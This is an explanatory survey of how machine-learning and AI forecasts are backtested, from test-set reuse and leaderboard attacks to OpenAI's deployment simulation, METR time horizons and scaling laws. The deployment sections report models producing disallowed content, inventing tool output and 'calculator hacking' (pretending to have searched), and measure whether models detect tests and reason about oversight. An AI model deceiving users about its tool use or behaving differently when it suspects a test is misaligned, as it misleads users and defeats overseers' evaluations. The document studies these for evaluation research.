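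Investment researchers may backtest thousands of variants of a trading rule on one price history. David Bailey and colleagues proposed the probability of backtest overfitting to measure how misleading such a search is. The researcher divides the history into an even number of blocks, chooses half of them, finds the variant that did best there, and checks its rank in the other half. This is repeated for every possible choice of half, which with 16 blocks means 12,870 splits. The estimated probability is the share of splits in which the winner falls below the median in the other half, and it is about 50% when the search selects only noise. The estimate measures how reliable the search is and doesn't guarantee that the chosen variant is profitable. If every variant loses money but one reliably loses less, the estimate will be close to zero. Many of the splits also choose a rule on later data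 and test it on earlier data, which no investor could do.

### When earlier scores guide the next model

Corrections for a known list of models don't cover a developer who sees each score and designs the next model in response. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show that this can inflate test scores. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a simulated coin toss. Their analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard error in both, then combined 500 of them by majority vote to predict the label. This classifier was right more than 63% of the time on both sets, although no classifier can beat 50% on new cases.

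The analyst used the held-out set only to check attributes one at a time, and each check caused little overfitting by itself. Attributes that pass have an average held-out correlation of about 0.015, or 1.5 standard errors. But the sum of 500 votes favours the right label by about 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. Under a normal approximation, the majority vote is therefore right 63% of the time. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have prevented this.

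Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst may ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy.

1. The algorithm computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway.
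3. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any single record. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the training set gives inaccurate answers to only a few of them.

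For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the proof's formula requires about 69 million held-out cases. Testing 1,000 models fixed in advance would require about 2,100 cases at the same tolerance and confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. In their simulation, looser settings with 10,000 cases prevented the overfitting, though the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points.

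Competitions need less than this, since a leaderboard only has to show the best score so far. On Kaggle, which hosts such contests, entrants submit predicted labels and see their score on a public part of the test set. The hosts rank the final entries on a private part. Blum and Hardt describe an attack, similar to the noise experiment, in which the attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50% and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 public labels and 1,000 submissions, the vote should score about 61% on the public part and 50% on the private part.

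Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Even without a margin, only about seven of 1,000 random submissions would set a new record, so an attacker would have very few successful submissions to combine. For k submissions and a test set of n examples, the error of the best score so far is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the entrant chooses the submissions. No mechanism can get below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2). The drawback of the Ladder is that entrants don't learn how their other submissions scored.

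Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest through a version whose margin is one standard error of the difference between submissions. The rankings hardly changed, but that contest had little overfitting to begin with.

The protection weakens when an entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The protection also weakens when a benchmark reports several scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers leaderboards on which users weight the criteria as they like, so that many more submissions can rank first under some weighting. In the worst case, the test set has to grow with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k.

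Allouah and Duchi tested this on four language-model benchmarks by submitting random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combining the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, an average of 49% of trials produced a false winner, a combined rule that came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. The average rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one dominated. On HELM Lite, the rate rose from under 1% to 99%. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Safety evaluations commonly report many criteria, so good experience with single-score leaderboards may not carry over to them.

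### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models changed only slightly. For example, the model ranked first on the old ImageNet set came third on the new one, and the model ranked fourth came first.

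Sampling error can't explain such drops, because with 10,000 new images it is about one point either way. That leaves overuse of the old test sets or a difference between the old and new images. If overuse were the cause, later models should have lost more because they had gone through more rounds of tuning, but they lost less. A gain of one point on the corresponding old set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set.

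Those slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a model near 100% has less room to fall. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that allows for this. If a classifier has skill s, and the difficulty of the images is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})=\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Making the images harder on average lowers this quantity by the same amount for every classifier and preserves the ranking. For the seven CIFAR-10 models that the paper reports in detail, the fall is between 0.42 and 0.47, with no trend from the weakest (85.6% on the old set) to the strongest (98.4%). For the eight ImageNet models it is between 0.31 and 0.36, and slightly larger for the better ones. On CIFAR-10, then, the more heavily tuned models did not suffer more, and on ImageNet any such effect was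 small.

There is also direct evidence that the choice of images affects accuracy. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues had asked paid workers which candidate images showed a given object, and they built three test sets that differed in how often workers had to select an image for it to be included. All the images were correctly labelled. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the set meant to match ImageNet's own selection rate, 3.2 points below on a stricter set, and 2.1 points above on the images that workers selected most often. Details of data cleaning thus changed accuracy by about 14 points with no change in the models. The researchers could not say what made the less frequently selected images harder. They also could not exclude the possibility that overuse of the original test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because testing this would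 require new images drawn from the original process.

### What later replications found

Roelofs and colleagues then looked at Kaggle contests. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), public leaderboards predicted the private rankings remarkably well, even with thousands of teams in a contest. One explanation is that entrants respond only to clear improvements, roughly as the Ladder would make them. Another is that the models resemble one another, so there are fewer distinct candidates than submissions, as in the example with ρ = 0.75. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

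Results for language models were more mixed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new counterpart to the benchmark GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, and several model families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests contamination of the training text. Contamination is a different and more serious problem than selecting models on a test set, because a model can memorise answers from its training text, while selection by score passes on only a little information about the test set.

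In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) isolated the effect of choosing hyperparameters by test score. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings for one type of network, selected the best setting by validation score and the best by test score, and compared the two on the test set. Both methods chose the same settings in nearly half the CIFAR-10 runs but in only about an eighth of the runs on MRPC, a small paraphrase task. Tuning on the test set raised scores significantly on every benchmark, but in 20 of 24 combinations of network and benchmark the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set.

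The standard deviation that Fregonara and colleagues report includes the effect of drawing new data for each run, which would raise or lower two models' scores together. A gain of half a standard deviation from tuning on the test set could therefore still determine which of two similar models scores higher, if only one was tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues accept that such a comparison is unfair, and urge researchers to disclose test-set tuning. They also tried only thirty random settings, far fewer than the thousands of submissions in Allouah and Duchi's attacks.

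### Models that the test score cannot separate

Even a perfectly measured test score may not identify the best model for use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. In the earlier notation, these models have about the same R_P, and nothing in the procedure favours those with a low R_Q.

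"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that were trained identically except for the random seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores are roughly normal, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on ImageNet and 11 points apart on the pixelated images. The correlation between the two scores was indistinguishable from zero, so picking the copy with the best ImageNet score would have been no better than picking at random for accuracy on the pixelated images.

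The same happened with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs could not easily explain the difference. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from the familiar case in which a model learns a shortcut that works on the training data. A shortcut that improves the held-out score should cause similar errors in every copy, but here some copies did well on the new camera type and others did badly, which could not be seen in the held-out scores.

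Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) seem to contradict this in *Accuracy on the Line*. Across more than 3,000 trained models, they found that accuracy on the training distribution predicted accuracy on a different one almost perfectly in many cases. On the same normal scale as before, a straight line related accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on four other image collections with an R² above 0.99, and accuracy on earlier satellite photographs to accuracy on later ones with an R² of 0.98. Changing the network, its settings, the amount of data or the length of training changed both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

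The two results are compatible because the models in them span very different ranges of accuracy. Suppose that out-of-distribution accuracy equals in-distribution accuracy minus a constant, plus scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point. Among models whose in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 100/(100 + 1), or 99%. Among models within about 0.1 points of one another, it is 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or 1%. A developer can therefore safely discard a model that is 10 points behind on the ordinary test set. But most decisions before a release are between near-equal finalists, and that test provides almost no information about which of them will do best on other data.

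Under some shifts, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy no longer follow a linear relationship. On slides of breast tissue, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. The linear fit was also loose for wildlife photographs from new cameras, with an R² of 0.54 for models trained from scratch. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which out-of-distribution performance fell as in-distribution performance rose. On such datasets, a researcher who shortlists models by in-distribution score will miss those that perform best out of distribution.

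*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reproduced such a reversal with digits whose colour usually indicated the label. Accuracy on test data resembling the training data rose together with accuracy on shifted data when few training labels were wrong, but the two moved in opposite directions when many were. On satellite images with wrong labels, stopping training before the model had memorised those labels restored the positive relation.

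Prompt detectors look more like these exceptions than like CIFAR-10. Fomin's probes on four language models had nearly equal cross-validation AUCs but differed far more on held-out datasets, where the probe with the lowest cross-validation AUC ranked second. A developer would do better to choose among such similar models using data from an unfamiliar source, but the selection effect would apply there too, usually with fewer cases. For the retinal models, there were only 287 photographs from the new camera. If ten equally good models were each right on 90% of such photographs, with independent errors, the one with the highest score would appear 2.7 points more accurate than it was. The developer would need more photographs from that camera to find its true accuracy.

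## Predicting how a new AI model will behave after release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to estimate how often the model will misbehave with real users. Most safety tests can't measure that rate, because evaluators choose prompts that are likely to make the model misbehave. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 21% of its replies to one such set of prompts, but in only 0.06% of its replies to ChatGPT users.

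### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate the rate from past conversations. Their method, which they developed at OpenAI and call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
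2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have a grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

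In the notation used earlier, P consists of the new model's replies to the old model's users, and Q consists of its replies to the new model's users. The two should be close, but users may ask for different things once they have a better model, and the simulation may not reproduce the tools the model has in real use. The method also covers only one reply per conversation, though simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

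Using the same grader before and after release makes the forecast and measured rates comparable but also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

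### What OpenAI fixed in advance

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts, the 20 categories of misbehaviour, the two weeks of use that would count, the scoring rule and the statistical tests. They also registered two baselines. One was the "no change" forecast that had done well for exchange rates. Here, it meant that each misbehaviour would be as common as with GPT-5.2.

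The other baseline used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn a failure rate x on these prompts into a forecast q of the rate in use, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta$$

The baseline's two coefficients were estimated from only three earlier models, so its poor forecasts may be due to the fit rather than the prompts. For example, it forecast 0.7 cases of help with non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 11.4.

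The score is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the forecast made the observed result. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the score per reply is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Lower scores are better, and on average a forecaster gets the lowest score by stating the true rate. For a rare behaviour with true rate θ, a wrong forecast raises the expected score by about

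$$\theta\log\frac{\theta}{p}-\theta+p$$

The penalty for forecasting half the true rate is therefore 100 times as large for a behaviour that occurs 200 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs twice. The average over categories depends mostly on common misbehaviour, whether or not it is the most harmful. Williams and colleagues say they care more about errors measured as ratios, but chose this score because ratios are hard to test statistically.

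Like the Diebold–Mariano test, this test averages the differences in score between the simulation and a baseline, here with one difference for each category. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The p-value is the share of all possible combinations of signs that would favour the simulation at least as much as the observed combination does.

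The study partly departed from its registered plan. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected errors in both baselines.

| Version of the analysis | Categories won against "no change" | p | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p |
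|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Because of a typing error, the registered "no change" baseline gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322.3, so "no change" was a good forecast in that category once the error was corrected. By the formula above, this correction alone changes the average from favouring the simulation to favouring the baseline. Williams and colleagues say the final result against Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmatory either, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

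### How well the forecasts did

The simulation did best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the test prompts, so this baseline could not predict a change. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight and Challenging Prompts in nine.

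"No change" was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), emphasises the first group because those categories matter most in deciding whether to release a model. That is reasonable, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, and selecting them afterwards biases the comparison against "no change". A forecaster could toss a coin for each category to predict whether its rate would double or halve. In the first group, this would beat "no change" whenever the coin gave the right direction, which would happen in at least 8 of the 11 categories about 11% of the time.

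Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and measured rates, over 60 combinations of category and release. As with gene expression, most of this correlation arises because some categories are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change". Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

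The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The rate had tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, whereas a developer who trusted the simulation would have expected the problem to nearly disappear.

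### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own users. Let r(X→Y) be the rate of misbehaviour when model X replies to conversations taken from model Y's users, and r(X) the rate in X's real use. The forecast error then splits into two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

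The first ratio on the right measures the effect of replaying an older model's conversations. The second measures the effect of the simulated environment, since its two rates use the same model and the same source of conversations. The ratios can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since corrected, between the software they used to generate the replies and the software that serves ChatGPT users. If they are right, forecasts for later models should be much better, but only another comparison after a release can test this.

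Changes in what users ask had a smaller effect. Rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week while the same model was in use, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the change between successive models. Williams and colleagues therefore think they should have sampled only the latest conversations. The weekly figures don't prove that this would have helped, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

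### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Because the simulation starts from real conversations, it gives the model few signs that it is being tested. To measure this on GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also had other copies check the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for any reasoning about oversight.

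| Material | Judged to be a test | Remarks about an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

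In the notation of the section on alignment training, a is about 0.051 and b is about 0.054. If the model misbehaves less when it suspects a test, the difference between a and b would distort the measured rate by less than 0.3% of its value. On the scheming tests, a is close to 1, so they measure almost exclusively how the model behaves when it suspects a test. These conclusions assume that the separate copy's verdicts match what the model believed while it was replying. The simulated conversations in this comparison also came from GPT-5.2 itself. In a real forecast, another model has written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice a difference in style.

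### Agents and rare failures

An agent working on a programming project may make hundreds of tool calls to read or change files and send network requests. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

Williams and colleagues measured realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asking it to identify the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help. When that model could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The researchers had tuned the instructions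 for both models over eight rounds, so a judge not used in the tuning might identify the real ending more often. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as in the originals. This is evidence that the environment is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

A method's ability to find new kinds of misbehaviour is harder to validate than its estimates of how often known kinds occur. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in these releases. In a retrospective test, the automated audit of a simulated deployment found it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit after release found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases on average, and the probability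 of fewer than 10 would be only 0.5%. The prediction depends on their assumption that the audit always notices a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and the single success with calculator hacking is little evidence for that assumption.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so developers still need to test for such failures by deliberately trying to provoke them.

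### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, published with the consent of the users, who got free access in return. Williams and colleagues had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

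Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. Part of that agreement again arises because some misbehaviours are common in every model, so a more informative test is whether WildChat forecasts rank the models correctly within a category. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at similar rates on WildChat and in real use, although the models in the original conversations lacked this tendency.

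Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer has difficulty telling whether the model was uncertain.

WildChat's short chats were much less useful for predicting behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected to such behaviour than for the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, since those six make up most of the eight misalignment categories. A few extreme values may dominate the ratio. Larger errors are still expected for these six categories, because replaying old conversations can't show what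 a model does in situations they don't contain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their replies misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, the automated audit described earlier, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This could mean that models have a general tendency to behave well or badly, which shows up in both ordinary chats and dangerous situations. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as inventing facts, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence about behavior in dangerous situations. They don't know which explanation is right.

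### Extrapolating time horizons

Developers and governments also want to know what future models will be able to do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures ability by a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and fitted this curve for each model:

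$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here t is the average time people took when they completed the task successfully, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Their fit ended with models from early 2025, so later models provide an out-of-sample test. On METR's revised set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, so at a doubling time of 207 days its horizon would be 60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes. The table also gives predictions for other doubling times.

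| Assumption | Projected horizon, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| No change | 60 minutes |
| Doubling every 240 days | 132 minutes |
| Doubling every 207 days | 150 minutes |
| Doubling every 166 days | 188 minutes |
| Doubling every 143 days (fit to 2024 models) | 225 minutes |
| Measured, Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |

The measured horizon is more than twice the main projection, which falls below the measurement's 95% interval. The trend was still far more accurate than a forecast of no change. The horizon doubled 2.4 times and the trend predicted 1.3 doublings, so the trend missed by 1.1 doublings and a no-change forecast would have missed by 2.4. That gives the trend a skill of 1 − 1.1/2.4, or about 0.55, relative to no change. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might have sped up in 2024, and the faster rate gives a projection closer to the measured horizon, but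 nobody could have been sure in advance that it was the right rate to use.

The result also depends on the set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted the 207-day trend to an older set. On that set, METR (2026) gives a horizon of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5. The trend projects 140 minutes for Opus 4.5 from the 56-minute starting point, which is inside that interval. However, the older set contained too few long tasks to show whether the forecast had failed. A stricter test would use an interval for the ratio of the two horizons, because both models attempted the same tasks and their errors are correlated. Either test would still be a single comparison between two models.

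### How far the trend can be checked

With the revised tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These fits include Opus 4.5, so its horizon can't be used to test them. Starting from a horizon of 320 minutes, the three fits give forecasts of about 19, 37 and 92 hours a year later.

METR could not have used the same tasks to distinguish between those forecasts. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The revised set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

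Measurements of how long people take are a source of error for shorter tasks too. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time is more robust because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect it, though an error that grows with the length of the task would. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

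A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's curve with a flexible function estimated from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. The function is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted success better than METR's in five-fold cross-validation. But the curves don't use release dates, so the cross-validation tests the estimated horizons and not the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute.

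*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that capabilities may level off rather than keep growing exponentially. It acknowledges that it judged its curves on the data used to fit them, that METR's study did the same, and that its own curves have more parameters than METR's. A curve that will level off later can look exponential in its early part, so a good fit to past models doesn't show which kind of curve is right. Testing that requires future models for which the two curves predict different results.

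A forecast that is correct for METR's tasks may not apply to other work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though performance on these improved at a similar rate. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

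Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. Five months at one company is a short test, but this is the kind of evidence needed, because it tests the forecast on the work people want to predict.

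### Forecasters and scaling laws

Forecasters have also been too cautious about AI progress in at least one well-documented case. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", who have good records on other questions. Four of the questions asked how AI would do by 2025 on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The four questions are far from independent, since faster progress than expected would affect all of them, so the results are weak evidence of which group would forecast better over another period.

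Developers can test their own forecasts more often because they train many small models before a large one. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the amount of computation used to train it. To backtest a scaling law, researchers fit it to the smaller models and compare its prediction for the largest model with that model's actual performance.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compares a simple power law with a more flexible formula. Both predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation to within 3 percentage points on average. The power law was slightly more accurate and generally more robust when the researchers changed which models they held out, though the flexible formula sometimes did better.

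Distance from the training data matters here, as it did for forest maps. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict how often a model with 12 billion parameters would solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. For one or 100 attempts, the forecasts were reliable only if the largest model used for fitting had at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. For 10,000 attempts, the minimum was about a thirtieth. When only smaller models were used, the errors grew and the fitted coefficients became unreliable.

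Small models often can't solve any of a benchmark's problems, in which case their scores contain almost no information about larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore also tests the small models with hints. It compares the resulting forecasts with those from a simple S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints, and reports that the hints make it possible to identify the scaling law in many cases where the scores without hints are not enough. The improvement comes from more informative data, as in perturbation experiments on genes.

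These backtests mostly predict an average over many problems. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a study by Owen which found that computation predicted overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. A safety evaluator often needs a forecast for one ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, and a good record of predicting average scores is weak evidence that such a forecast will be right.
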